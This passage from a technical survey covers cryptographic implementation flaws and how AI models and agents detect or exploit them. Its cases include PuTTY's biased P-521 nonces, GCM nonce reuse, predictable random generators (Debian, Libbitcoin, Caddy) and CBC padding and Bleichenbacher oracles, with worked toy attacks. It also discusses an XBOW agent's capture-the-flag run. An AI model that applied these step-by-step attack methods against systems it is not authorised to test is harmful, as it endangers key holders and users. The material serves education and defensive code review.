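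Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, found the flaw while testing 24 SSH programs. They used their own private keys, which let them compute the nonce behind each signature, and tested at least 10,000 nonces per program for bias. Only PuTTY's nonces were biased. They then ran the lattice attack 1,024 times for each number of signatures. A simple estimate of the number needed is 521/9, or 57.9. The attack succeeded more than half the time with 58 signatures and every time with 60, taking at most 67 seconds per run.

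| Nonces | Known bits each | Fewest signatures by the estimate | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits, for a 256-bit q | 128 | 2 | 75% success with 2 |
| 512 bits, for a 521-bit q | 9 | 58 | Over 50% success with 58, 100% with 60 |

With only one known bit per nonce and a 256-bit q, the estimate is 256 signatures. But the lattice would be very large, and the vector of nonces would be barely shorter than many other vectors in it. For such small leaks, attackers can instead use a method based on Fourier analysis, which needs far more signatures.

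Collecting 60 PuTTY signatures was harder than recovering the key from them. SSH sends login signatures inside the encrypted connection, so an eavesdropper can't see them. In the public disclosure, *CVE-2024-31497*, Bäumer (2024) explains that an attacker could get signatures from a malicious server that the victim logs in to, or from public code changes that the victim has signed with the same key. The flaw affected PuTTY versions 0.68 to 0.80 and programs that include its code, such as FileZilla and WinSCP. Version 0.81 fixed the nonces, but old signatures could still reveal the key, so Bäumer advised users to revoke every P-521 key they had used with an affected version.

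### Deterministic nonces and their limits

PuTTY 0.81 adopted RFC 6979, the standard way to compute nonces without a random number generator. The signer feeds the private key and message hash into a keyed hash function, generates a candidate as long as q, and tries again if the candidate is too large. Different messages get unrelated nonces, and signing the same message twice produces the same signature. A broken random number generator can no longer cause a repeat, and generating candidates as long as q avoids the bias in PuTTY's earlier P-521 nonces.

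The protection depends on following RFC 6979 itself, since PuTTY's old nonces were also deterministic and still exposed keys. A verifier can't tell from a signature how the signer chose k. Deterministic nonces can also help an attacker with physical access to a device. If the attacker has it sign a message twice and disturbs the second calculation after the device has computed k, the two signatures may share a nonce but use different hashes. Mixing fresh randomness into the calculation of k makes this attack harder. RFC 6979 also doesn't prevent leaks while the device uses the nonce, for example through the time it takes to compute kG.

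Ed25519, a newer signature scheme, has deterministic nonces built in. Bäumer and colleagues found that it accounted for 48% of the SSH keys on GitHub in January 2025, compared with under 1% for ECDSA.

### Reused nonces in encryption

Counter mode encrypts a message by combining it with random-looking bits, called the keystream, using exclusive or (XOR). XOR gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If two messages use the same keystream, the keystream cancels, so the XOR of the ciphertexts equals the XOR of the messages.

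If a sender encrypts the answers Y (01011001) and N (01001110) with the same keystream, 01011100, the ciphertexts are 00000101 and 00010010, and their XOR is 00010111. An attacker who knows that the first answer was Y can XOR 01011001 with 00010111 to get 01001110, which is N. With longer texts, an attacker who knows neither message can guess a common word in one and check whether readable text appears in the other.

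AES-GCM encrypts in counter mode, so it has the same problem, and a repeated nonce also breaks its authentication. The tag is a polynomial in a secret number H, with the ciphertext blocks as coefficients, plus a mask that depends on the nonce. H stays the same until the key changes.

A small version with arithmetic mod 101 shows the attack. (Real GCM uses a different arithmetic on 128-bit blocks and also includes the message's length.) For a ciphertext of two blocks, let the tag be c₁·H² + c₂·H + mask. Under the same nonce, the ciphertext (3, 8) has tag 31 and (5, 1) has tag 80. Subtracting the first tag from the second removes the mask and leaves 2H² − 7H = 49. The solutions mod 101 are 7 and 47, and a trial forgery shows which is right. If H is 7, the mask is 31 − 3 · 49 − 8 · 7, which is 30 mod 101. The attacker can now compute a valid tag for any ciphertext under that nonce. Knowing H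 also lets the attacker alter messages under other nonces, because the mask for each message can be worked out from its valid tag.

Random GCM nonces are safe only for a limited number of messages. The usual nonce has 96 bits, so the chance of a repeat is about one in nine billion after 2³² messages, but nearly 40% after 2⁴⁸. Shorter random nonces collide much sooner. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) discusses a real flaw of this kind that the US vulnerability database lists as exposure of sensitive information, so a person or agent searching it for nonce reuse would miss the flaw. AES-GCM-SIV, a related mode, is designed so that a repeated nonce reveals only whether two messages are identical.

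### Why one attack is easier to automate

A program can find repeated signature nonces without analyzing the software that generated them. It sorts the signatures by r, looks for equal r values under the same public key, applies the two formulas and checks whether dG matches the public key. GCM nonces usually travel unencrypted with the message, so repeats are just as easy to find, but to read the messages the attacker needs some knowledge of their contents.

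A biased nonce leaves no such mark, because each signature looks normal. The solver has to infer the bias from source code or guess it, then collect enough signatures and scale the lattice correctly. If the attack fails, the nonces may be unbiased, the assumed limit may be wrong, or there may be too few signatures. A correct key can still be verified, so an agent can try several limits and, as with Coppersmith's method, test its script on a key it already knows.

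The lattice attack on slightly faulty nonces is well documented. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) is meant to teach it to readers who know nothing about lattices.

### What models have done with these attacks

Even the simple attack requires modular division. Wang and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao-Seed-1.6, working without tools, got one such division wrong.

In *KryptoPilot*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 nine difficult competition challenges on topics that included the hidden number problem, with one reply for each. The model reasoned correctly on two challenges unaided, on four when given the abstract of the research paper behind the attack, and on all nine when given the full paper. Its code was less reliable. Even when GPT-5.1 had the full paper, another model compared its code with reference solutions and scored it below 50% on four of the nine challenges.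 In the worst cases, it had rewritten complicated algorithms instead of using existing libraries.

Liu and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge held the model back more than weak reasoning did. The experiment only partly supports this, because the full paper contains the attack. The model could recognise how a published method applied, but the experiment does not show that it could have found the method itself.

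The KryptoPilot agent can search for papers and code while it works. In one challenge, a random number generator revealed the low bits of one value and the high bits of another. The agent rejected two simpler approaches, recognised a hidden number problem, looked up how to model it and used existing lattice software to recover the generator's state. But it often failed on attacks that build up evidence over many interactions, because it looked for a clear result at each step. This is a serious problem for attacks on biased nonces, because even a correct attack on PuTTY fails with too few signatures and succeeds once there are 60.

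Neither study gives a separate solve rate for repeated or biased nonces. The best models can probably carry out the standard attacks, but this is an inference from Claude's attack on HAWK.

Evidence from code is also thin, and most of it concerns code that models write. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested three older models by requesting 240 short encryption programs. Only 56 compiled, and one of those reused a nonce. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it in response to a prompt that first asked for the cipher's most critical security requirement, which is never to repeat a nonce. The program generated a random nonce correctly, then used it in two encryption calls. Both calls encrypted the same text, so the repeated keystream revealed nothing about it, but the two different tags could help an attacker forge messages.

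Elsayed and colleagues list nonce reuse among the models' systematic failures, but one case in 56 is weak evidence for that. Their comparison of checking tools is more informative. The static analyser CodeQL missed the reuse and raised two false alarms about code that creates a nonce of zeros and immediately fills it with random bytes. A purpose-built checker found the reuse by tracking which variable the program passed to each encryption call.

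*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found at least one cryptographic flaw in 56% to 89% of the Python samples from each of seven models. Nonce reuse is one of the 58 types of flaw it looked for, but it gives no separate rate for nonce reuse.

None of these studies measures how often a model reviewing someone else's code notices a nonce flaw. PuTTY's flaw would be a demanding test, because the program never repeats a nonce or calls a weak random number generator. A reviewer has to notice that the hash output, which was long enough for DSA, is nine bits too short for one of the elliptic curves added 13 years later.

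## Recognising predictable random numbers

PuTTY's developers avoided random number generators, but most programs have to use one. Their keys, session tokens and password-reset links are only as hard to guess as the generator's output.

### What a cryptographic generator has to guarantee

A cryptographic random number generator must meet two conditions. An attacker who has seen any amount of its output must have no feasible way to guess the next bit much better than chance, and one who captures its internal state must not be able to work out its earlier output.

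Cryptographers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy. Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that a fair coin toss has one bit, and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has about 0.8. A generator can stretch a short seed into a long output, but the output has no more entropy than the seed.

Random number generators usually fail in one of three ways. The programmer picks one that was never meant for security, seeds a good one from too few possible values, or requests output before the machine has gathered any entropy. The last problem mostly affects devices that create keys when they first start, such as the routers that ended up sharing RSA primes. *How not to generate random numbers*, a set of slides by Heninger, lists the choices for a generator that gets a request too early, which are to withhold output, produce it anyway or raise an error.

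### Working backwards from the output

The simplest ordinary generator is the linear congruential generator, which computes each output from the last as

x′ = a·x + c mod m.

Suppose a generator computes each output by multiplying the previous one by a, adding c and reducing the result mod m, where m = 101. Its first three outputs are 10, 73 and 9. Subtracting neighbouring outputs removes c, so the second difference is a times the first, mod 101. The differences are 63 and −64, and −64 is 37 mod 101. The inverse of 63 is 93, because 63 · 93 = 5,859 = 58 · 101 + 1. So a = 37 · 93 = 3,441, which is 7 mod 101, and c = 73 − 7 · 10 = 3. The next output must be 7 · 9 + 3 = 66.

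Hiding the modulus *m* of a linear congruential generator doesn't help much. The outputs 10, 73, 9, 66 and 61 have differences 63, −64, 57 and −5. Modulo *m*, each difference is the multiplier *a* times the one before, so for any three consecutive differences, the product of the outer two minus the square of the middle one is a multiple of *m*. The differences here give 63 · 57 − 64² = −505 and 64 · 5 − 57² = −2,929. Their greatest common divisor is 101, which is the modulus.

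Predicting the Mersenne Twister, which Python's random module uses, requires more outputs but no harder mathematics. Its state is a list of 624 words of 32 bits. To produce each output, it takes one word and applies four steps, each of which XORs the word with a shifted copy of itself, sometimes with certain bits masked out. Every step is reversible. For example, 1011 XORed with its copy shifted two places right, 0010, gives 1001. The first two bits, 10, have not changed, and they are also the bits that were XORed into the last two. XORing 01 with 10 therefore restores the original 11.

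Undoing the four steps on 624 consecutive outputs therefore gives 624 consecutive words. The generator computes each new word from the words 624, 623 and 227 places back, so those 624 words are enough to predict every later output. With only 623 outputs, one bit of the state would remain unknown.

If a website makes 128-bit password-reset tokens with this generator, each token uses four outputs. An attacker who requests 156 resets for their own account, with no other requests in between, can then calculate the token the next user will get, even if the generator was seeded perfectly.

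### Counting the seeds

An attacker who can't see hundreds of outputs may still be able to guess the seed. A 32-bit seed has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in 72 minutes. At the same speed, trying every 256-bit key would take about 4 × 10⁶³ years. A program that expands a 32-bit seed into a 256-bit key can produce only 2³² different keys, however random they look.

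### Debian's missing seed

Debian, a version of Linux, distributes its own copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL. In May 2006 a Debian maintainer asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing two lines that triggered warnings from Valgrind, a memory-checking tool. Someone, apparently an OpenSSL developer, replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them". One line was unnecessary, but the other mixed the seed data into the generator. After the change, Cox explains, the library kept raising its entropy estimate without adding any entropy, so it never reported a shortage.

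The keys still varied mainly with the process ID, a number from 32,768 possible values that Linux gives each running program. They also depended on the type of processor and on whether a certain file existed. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) counted three cases of each, which makes 32,768 · 3 · 3 = 294,912 possible keys of any one size. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days and look up a server's public key in the list.

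Luciano Bello found the flaw in 2008. In Debian's advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) announced a corrected package and told users to replace every key that the faulty versions had generated. DSA keys generated elsewhere also needed replacing if an affected machine had signed with them, because the nonces in those signatures were predictable.

Replacing the keys took far longer than fixing the code. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Of those vulnerable at the start, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Some certificate authorities issued new certificates for weak keys. In 2013, a scan still found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 SSH hosts (Heninger, 2017, *Random number generation done wrong*).

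### Libbitcoin's clock

In July 2023, thieves emptied cryptocurrency wallets whose owners had taken the unusual precaution of creating them on laptops with no internet connection. Distrust's *Technical write-up* describes how the victims and their friends found the cause (CVE-2023-39910). Two victims had used the command "bx seed" in Libbitcoin Explorer, a command-line tool. The group traced the command through the tool's source code to a Mersenne Twister random number generator seeded with 32 bits of the system clock.

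In a test, the official program was run twice with the clock frozen at the same instant, and it printed the same 24 secret words both times, starting with "milk sad". A thief could try all 2³² seeds in a few days on a gaming PC, checking each candidate wallet's addresses against the public blockchain. Distrust found more than 2,600 used Bitcoin wallets of this kind, though most may belong to one owner, and estimated that thieves stole over $900,000 across several currencies.

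The Libbitcoin team said that this was not a bug, because its documentation advised against using the command for real wallets. The researchers found one mild warning, and several official examples that used the command with no warning. When they published in August 2023, the latest version, 3.6.0, was still affected. Owners could protect their money only by moving it to a wallet made with other software.

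### Caddy's login nonces

The third case, which is less clear-cut, involves caddy-security, a plug-in for the Caddy web server that lets people log in through services such as Google using the OAuth protocol. Trail of Bits' *Security flaws in an SSO plugin for Caddy* (2023) reports that the plug-in generated OAuth nonces with math/rand, the ordinary random number generator in the Go programming language, and seeded it from the time. A predictable nonce could let an attacker replay someone's login. The plug-in also used insecure randomness for API keys and the secrets behind multifactor login codes. Go reduces any seed for this generator modulo 2³¹ − 1, so there are at most about 2.1 billion possible sequences, however precise the clock.

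The maintainers said in August 2023 that they had no near-term plans to act. A later change replaced the functions with Go's cryptographic generator, crypto/rand, according to Miggo's *CVE-2024-21495*. Vulnerability databases differ on whether this fixed the problem. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-21495 Detail*, lists versions before 1.0.42 as vulnerable, while the Go vulnerability database's *Vulnerability Report* (2024) lists every version, with no known fix. The security company Snyk has withdrawn its advisory, *Insecure Randomness* (2024), as "not a vulnerability". That is hard to reconcile with the multifactor secrets, since anyone who can reproduce one can compute the user's login codes.

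### How to review code for weak randomness

A reviewer, human or model, can treat each random value in three steps.

1. Trace it back to its source. The name of a function is not enough. Cake Wallet, another cryptocurrency app, had a function called randomBytes with an optional setting, secure, that was off by default, so only the calls to it showed which generator the app used.
2. Count the real possibilities at the narrowest point on the way. Trust Wallet took its seed from a source meant to be unpredictable, not from the clock, but kept only 32 bits of it. Its 128-bit wallet secrets therefore had 2³² possible values, and thieves took about $170,000.
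3. Decide what the value has to be. Many random-looking values don't need to be secret, and some don't need to be random.

| Value | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Private key, session token, reset link, multifactor secret | Secret, with at least about 2¹²⁸ equally likely values (short-lived codes can be shorter if the server limits guesses) |
| ECDSA nonce | Secret, uniformly random and never repeated |
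| Starting value for AES in CBC mode | Unpredictable until the program encrypts, then public |
| AES-GCM nonce | Never repeated under one key |
| Random values that open a TLS connection | Unique, but public |
| Password salt | Different for each password |
| Retry delay, shuffled playlist, test data | No security requirement |

The third step can also show that a program is secure despite a broken generator. In the older form of TLS that Yilek and colleagues describe, the browser chose the shared secret and encrypted it with the server's RSA key. A Debian server with predictable randomness could therefore still have a secure connection if its long-term key was generated on an unaffected machine.

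An agent that suspects a clock-based seed can confirm it as the Libbitcoin researchers did, by freezing the clock and running the program twice. Identical secrets prove the flaw, but different secrets are only weak evidence that the generator is sound. Debian's flawed generator, for example, would have produced different secrets whenever the two runs had different process IDs.

### Why simple rules report too much

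A static analyser can easily find calls to an insecure generator but has trouble with the third step. In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, Andersson and Monperrus (2026) ran four analysers on 328 open-source projects and got 2,548 reports of insecure random numbers. Gosec, which compares function calls with a list of forbidden ones, produced 2,517 of them. Snyk Code produced 17 and CodeQL 14, while Gopher, which is supposed to cover this flaw, produced none.

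CodeQL reports so few because it looks for data that flows from math/rand into a cryptographic function, which excludes random numbers used for retry delays and shuffled lists. But such a rule can miss a login token that goes into a web address without passing through any cryptography. The study had no list of the real flaws, so it can't show how many of Gosec's reports were false or how many flaws CodeQL missed.

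Whether calls to Go's math/rand are predictable also depends on the Go version. Since Go 1.22, the package's default functions have used a cryptographic generator with a random seed, unless the program sets its own seed, as the Caddy plug-in did. A rule that flags every call does not distinguish predictable calls from unpredictable ones.

A language model can use evidence that rule-based checkers ignore, such as variable names, comments and surrounding code. If a random number sets how long a program waits before it reconnects, this evidence usually shows it, and the model can drop the report. It can also show that a harmless-looking "code" lets a user reset a password. Names can mislead a model too, so it should still trace the value to where the program uses it and the seed to its source.

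### Why statistical tests cannot certify a generator

Statistical tests check a generator's output for flaws such as unequal numbers of ones and zeros or repeating patterns. Failing badly is good evidence against a generator, but passing doesn't show whether an attacker can reproduce the output. For example, encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with AES under a key of all zeros should produce output that passes any standard test, yet anyone can compute it.

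Debian's generator had the same property. Cox thought it would have passed any randomness test run on a single process, because each stream looked random by itself, but other machines produced the same streams. Comparing keys from many machines could have exposed the flaw. With 32,768 equally likely process IDs, 213 keys from similar machines have an even chance of including a duplicate. For a 64-bit seed, the same check would need about five billion keys, so a reviewer has to examine a generator's design and seed to certify it.

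Password-strength meters have a similar flaw. They score a password by its length and characters, but how hard it is to guess depends on how it was chosen. A 16-character password has about 105 bits of entropy if a program picks each character uniformly at random from the 94 on a keyboard, and far fewer if the choices follow a pattern.

### What models find and what they write

Few studies measure how well models find weak randomness in other people's code. Andersson and Monperrus summarise three comparisons from 2024, in which language models covered more kinds of cryptographic misuse than static analysers but raised more false alarms. Those results are old and not specific to randomness. The 2025 and 2026 evidence comes mainly from puzzles such as those in AICrypto and CREBench. Neither gives a separate score for randomness, and a puzzle implies that there is something to find.

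There is more evidence on the code models write, though it is uneven. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 3,032 ChatGPT conversations containing code that used random numbers and found 17 instances of weak generation. The failure rate for keys and tokens could be much higher than 17 in 3,032, because the total includes code whose random numbers had nothing to do with security, and the search used fixed text patterns, which can miss flaws.

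A model can also be the generator. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular reports that the latest GPT, Claude and Gemini models all produced weak passwords when asked for them. According to TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password*, 50 passwords generated in separate sessions showed repetition and guessable patterns, although some strength checkers estimated that the models' passwords would take centuries to crack. Models are trained to produce likely text, whereas passwords need to be unpredictable. *FLIPS* (2026) uses these biases to tell models apart by applying NIST's statistical tests to the "random" sequences they write.

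Irregular warns that coding agents sometimes invent passwords this way while building software, and that users who don't review the code can easily miss it. A rule that looks for math/rand would also miss it, because the program contains a fixed string rather than a call to a generator. Moving the string into a protected settings file would hide it but leave it just as guessable. The agent should instead run a command that draws the password from the operating system's cryptographic generator.

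## Attacks that learn from a server's answers

Even a key from a perfect random number generator can't protect a message if the server that holds the key reveals something about whatever it decrypts. Such a server is called an oracle, because an attacker can send it chosen queries and learn about a secret from the answers. In the two best-known attacks of this kind, each answer is yes or no, and the attacker needs between a few thousand and a few million answers.

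### How CBC decrypts and checks a message

Cipher block chaining (CBC) is an older way to apply AES to a long message. The sender XORs each 16-byte block of the message with the previous ciphertext block, then encrypts the result. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender XORs it with a starting value, which usually travels with the message. The receiver reverses this:

message block = D(ciphertext block) ⊕ previous ciphertext block,

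where D is AES decryption under the secret key and ⊕ is XOR. Anyone who flips a bit in the previous ciphertext block therefore flips the same bit of the message block, without knowing the key.

Most messages don't fill their last block exactly. Under the usual padding rule, PKCS #7, the sender fills the gap with bytes whose value is the number of bytes added. "Hello world" has 11 bytes, so with 16-byte blocks it gets five bytes of value 5. A message that fills its last block exactly gets an extra block of padding. After decrypting, the receiver checks the padding and removes it, and many programs return an error if the check fails.

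### Vaudenay's attack

In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), Vaudenay showed that this error is enough to decrypt a message. Suppose a message block ends in the letter N, which is 01001110, and the previous ciphertext block ends in 01101100. The attacker can see the ciphertext byte but not the letter. D's output in that position must be 01101100 ⊕ 01001110 = 00100010, which the attacker can't see either.

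The attacker sends the server a forged block followed by the real ciphertext block, and tries all 256 values for the forged block's last byte. Nearly all of them produce bad padding. But 00100011 ⊕ 00100010 = 00000001, which is correct padding of one byte, so at 00100011 the server's response changes. The attacker then works backwards:

- 00100011 ⊕ 00000001 = 00100010, the output of D
- 00100010 ⊕ 01101100 = 01001110, the letter N

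To recover the next byte, the attacker aims for two padding bytes of value 2. They set the forged last byte to 00100010 ⊕ 00000010 = 00100000, which makes the last padding byte 2, and then search for a forged second-to-last byte that the server accepts. The attacker recovers the remaining bytes in the same way.

Each byte takes at most 256 queries and about 128 on average, so a 16-byte block takes at most about 4,096 and about 2,048 on average. The attack does not reveal the key or weaken AES itself. But an attacker who knows D's output for a block can also make that block decrypt to any chosen text by putting the right forged block in front of it.

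More than one value of the last byte can pass the check. If the second-to-last byte decrypts to 2, then a last byte of 2 also passes, and an attacker who assumes it was 1 gets the wrong answer. This happens about one time in 256 in a random block, but it is normal in the final block of a real message, because the original ciphertext already has valid padding. If the attacker changes only the last byte of the previous block, its original value always passes, and so does the value that produces a 1. To tell them apart, the attacker changes the second-to-last byte of the forged block and queries the server again. The block still passes only if its padding is a single 1.

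### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA

In the PKCS #1 v1.5 padding format for RSA encryption, a padded message consists of the bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and the data. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed how to decrypt any ciphertext using a server that reveals whether a decrypted message has this format.

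Multiplying an RSA ciphertext by sᵉ multiplies the hidden message m by s, modulo n. If the server accepts the new ciphertext, the attacker knows that m·s mod n starts with the bytes 0 and 2, and so lies in a narrow range. Each accepted multiplier s rules out most of the remaining values of m.

In a decimal version with n = 3233, the server accepts only numbers from 200 to 299, which start with 02 when written with four digits. The secret message is 248, and the attacker knows only that it is in this range.

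1. Multipliers from 2 to 10 can't work, because they take every candidate past 299 but not as far as 3233. The server rejects 11, 12 and 13. It accepts 14, because 14 · 248 = 3,472, which leaves a remainder of 239.
2. So 14m must lie between 3,433 and 3,532, which means m is between 246 and 252.
3. The attacker next tries 40. The server accepts it, because 40 · 248 = 9,920 leaves 221. Now 40m must lie between 9,899 and 9,998, so m is 248 or 249.
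4. Multiplying by 92 would turn 248 into 185 and 249 into 277. The server rejects 92, so m is 248.

With a real key, fewer than one random multiplier in 65,536 produces the right first two bytes and passes the other checks. Bleichenbacher estimated about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key, and in tests the attack took between 300,000 and two million. By the same estimate, finding the first few accepted multipliers takes nearly all of the queries. The thousand or so steps after that each roughly halve the range and take about 11,000 queries in total.

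### Why the attack came back

The designers of TLS kept the old padding and tried to keep servers from revealing whether it was valid. A server that finds bad padding is supposed to continue with a random secret, so that the connection fails later in the same way whatever the fault was.

Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, sent each server one correct message and four that were malformed in different ways, and looked for any difference in its behaviour. The differences they found included connection resets, timeouts and duplicate error alerts. The flaw affected 27 of the 100 most popular domains and about 2.8% of the top million. The team used the flaw to sign a message with Facebook's private key, which is possible because RSA signing and decryption are the same calculation. Facebook's first fix was incomplete, because the server still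 behaved differently when the team left out the last messages of the handshake.

On their website, *The ROBOT Attack*, the three researchers say that the flaw survived because the countermeasures are complex, and that timing-based versions tend to be very hard to exploit in practice. Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, showed that some are practical and called the result the Marvin attack. M2Crypto, a library that lets Python programs use OpenSSL, turned a padding failure into a Python exception, which changed the running time by about 0.6 microseconds out of 155. Kario could reliably tell padding failures from successes after 1,000 decryptions of each, and decrypted a message on an ordinary laptop in about nine hours, with 163,000 oracle calls. Each call took about 0.2 seconds on average, enough time for more than a thousand decryptions.

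### What removes the oracle

Authenticated encryption removes Vaudenay's oracle if the receiver checks the tag before the padding. TLS 1.0 had an authentication code, but the sender added the padding afterwards, so the receiver had to process the padding before checking the code. It was still hard to attack because a padding error ended the session, so an attacker could make only one wrong guess. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent a warning and continued the session, so Vaudenay considered it a perfect oracle.

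Uniform errors are a less reliable remedy because the responses have to match in wording, number, timing and effect on the connection. ROBOT and Marvin both exploited a difference that programmers had missed. For software that must still support the old RSA padding, Kario proposes that the library return a fake message, computed from the ciphertext and the private key, instead of reporting a padding error. Mozilla's NSS library adopted this, which cut its timing leak from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds.

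The most reliable way to prevent these attacks on RSA is to stop using it for encryption. TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange in 2018, and Böck and colleagues advise server owners to disable it in older versions too. A server without the flaw is still at risk if it shares its RSA key with a vulnerable server. OAEP, a newer RSA padding, resists Bleichenbacher's attack, but a faulty implementation can be even easier to attack, requiring about one query per bit of the modulus.

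### What the attacks require of an agent

An agent first has to notice that two responses differ. This is easier with the source code. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a prompt from a teaching competition that associates decrypting before verifying with a CBC padding oracle. Without the code, the agent has to experiment. Instructions for a security agent in Tessl's registry recommend recording the server's response to a random ciphertext and treating any different response as a sign of valid padding. This includes crashes, since a message with valid padding but garbled text can crash the program that reads it.

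The agent then needs a script that sends the queries and prints only the result. Sending 2,048 queries one at a time would far exceed the 100 actions that Wang and colleagues allow in AICrypto, and the responses would fill the model's context window. UC San Diego's *Homework 3* (2025), a student exercise with a planted oracle, has a 112-byte cookie. If the first 16 bytes are the starting value, six blocks remain, and decrypting them takes about 12,300 queries on average. At a limit of one query per second, this would take nearly three and a half hours, and a million queries for Bleichenbacher's attack would take about 12 days.

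Noise in the server's answers can break the simple loop. If one wrong guess in a hundred looks like a success and the right value comes after 127 wrong ones, a loop that stops at the first apparent success has a 72% chance of stopping too early. Retesting each apparent success a few times adds few queries and catches most of these errors. The script also has to handle the case where all 256 values seem to fail, because one wrong byte spoils the rest of the block.

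How the agent checks the recovered plaintext depends on the attack. With RSA, it can encrypt the recovered message, including its padding, and compare the result with the original ciphertext. With CBC, it doesn't have the key, so it has to check whether the text is readable and ends in valid padding, or submit the text and see whether it works.

### XBOW's captcha puzzle

*Breaking Crypto with XBOW* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2024) documents a July 2024 run in which XBOW, a security-testing agent from the company of the same name, solved a new puzzle in 17 minutes and 30 seconds. The puzzle was a website that stored the answer to an unreadable captcha in a CBC-encrypted cookie. The site returned "Invalid padding" when the padding was bad and "Invalid CAPTCHA!" when the padding was valid but the text was wrong. XBOW used this difference to decrypt the cookie, then created an account with the answer. This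 is a padding oracle attack, which Dolan-Gavitt had taught at New York University as the hardest attack in a two-week unit on breaking cryptography. But the puzzle's description included the words "Padding Oracle FTW", so XBOW did not have to work out which attack to use.

The scripts in XBOW's *Breaking a Cryptographic CAPTCHA with a CBC Padding Oracle*, which carry numbers from 3 to 90, show several wrong turns:

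- Script 12 had the test backwards. It counted every response without "Invalid CAPTCHA!" as a success, including padding errors, so it would have accepted the first value it tried for almost every byte. The agent still believed that it had decrypted the cookie.
- By script 54, altered cookies were causing server errors, and the agent concluded that it had bypassed the captcha. If the published answer belongs to the cookie in these scripts, the altered cookie actually had valid padding, preceded by a byte that isn't readable text. The error was probably the sign of valid padding that the agent needed.
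- Script 78 tested for "Invalid padding", which was correct. It should have printed the answer if it ran to the end, but in script 90 the agent was still guessing captcha values, including "valid" and a thousand letter As.

Luck also helped script 78, because it did not check for a false match. The answer has 14 characters, so the cookie ends in two padding bytes of value 2, and two values of the forged byte pass the padding check. On the same assumption about the cookie, the right value is 169 and the false one is 170. The script counted up, so it reached 169 first, but counting down would have given the wrong byte.

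### Planted oracles and faint ones

Models have improved much since that run, and *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* counts padding-oracle puzzles as settled. Liu and colleagues' KryptoPilot agent solved 26 of 33 cryptography challenges in six live competitions. In Fluri and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Mythos 5's attack on KINDI also used information about which ciphertexts the receiver accepted, much as Bleichenbacher's attack does.

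In a typical puzzle or benchmark, however, someone has set up the server to answer clearly, and often as many times as the agent likes. A real service's responses may differ only in whether it closes the connection. To find such differences, Böck and colleagues had to vary the cipher, leave out handshake messages, wait up to five seconds for each timeout and retest every apparent hit. Even then, some erratic servers looked vulnerable when they were not. An agent could run their scanner, but the team found several of the new signals by studying odd responses by hand. XBOW's run doesn't test whether an agent can do that, because the error was described in plain English in the server's responses.

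## Finding misused cryptographic libraries: models and static analysers

A padding oracle often begins when a programmer selects CBC mode in a single call to a cryptographic library and adds no authentication. The library works as documented, but the program that calls it is insecure. Such API misuse seems to be much more common than errors in the libraries themselves. *Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) reports that Lazar and colleagues traced 83% of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities to applications that misused a library, and the other 17% to faults in a library's own code. Programmers have long searched for misuse with static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it. Language models can now search for it too, with different strengths and weaknesses.

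### The main kinds of misuse

Andersson and Monperrus sort misuse in Go programs into 14 classes, most of which apply to any programming language. Two of them are weak random number generators and disabled certificate checks. The table lists the other main kinds, with real cases from their study.

| Misuse | Why it matters | Published case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm | An attacker can guess a 56-bit DES key or make two inputs with the same MD5 digest. | Beego, discussed below |
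| Fixed key | Anyone with a copy of the program has the key. | Kiali's default signing key let attackers forge login tokens (CVE-2020-1764). |
| Short key | An attacker can try every key. | DataHub signed its cookies with too short a key (CVE-2023-47640). |
| Static initialisation vector | Equal messages give equal ciphertexts. | NetBird (CVE-2024-41260) |
| Fixed password salt | One precomputed table of common passwords works against every user. | The backup tool Duplicacy |
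| Too few password-hash iterations | An attacker can test guesses quickly. | The library crypto-js used a single iteration by default (CVE-2023-46233). |
| Unchecked token signature | An attacker can invent a login token. | Unclear documentation for golang-jwt led developers to accept invalid tokens (CVE-2024-51744). |

Three of these take only two lines of Python. The first example has a fixed key:

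```python
key = b"sixteen byte key"
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
```

The mode is sound and the library picks a fresh nonce, but the key is in the source code. The second example has a static initialisation vector, the starting value for CBC:

```python
iv = b"0000000000000000"
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
```

Two messages that begin with the same 16 bytes now produce the same first ciphertext block, so an eavesdropper can tell when a message repeats. The third example turns a password into a key with too few iterations:

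```python
salt = os.urandom(16)
key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, salt, 1000)
```

The function repeats a hash to slow down anyone guessing passwords. *CRYPTBARA* (Cho, Yu and Woo) cites a recommendation of 600,000 iterations from OWASP, a web security organisation. At 1,000 iterations, an attacker can test passwords 600 times as fast. The paper's detector accepts 100,000 or more, so it would pass code with as few as a sixth of the iterations OWASP recommends. The right threshold for such a rule rises as computers get faster.

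### How the analysers follow a key

The simplest analysers look for forbidden function names or values. That fails when the value is somewhere else in the program:

```python
def load_key():
    return b"sixteen byte key"

key = load_key()
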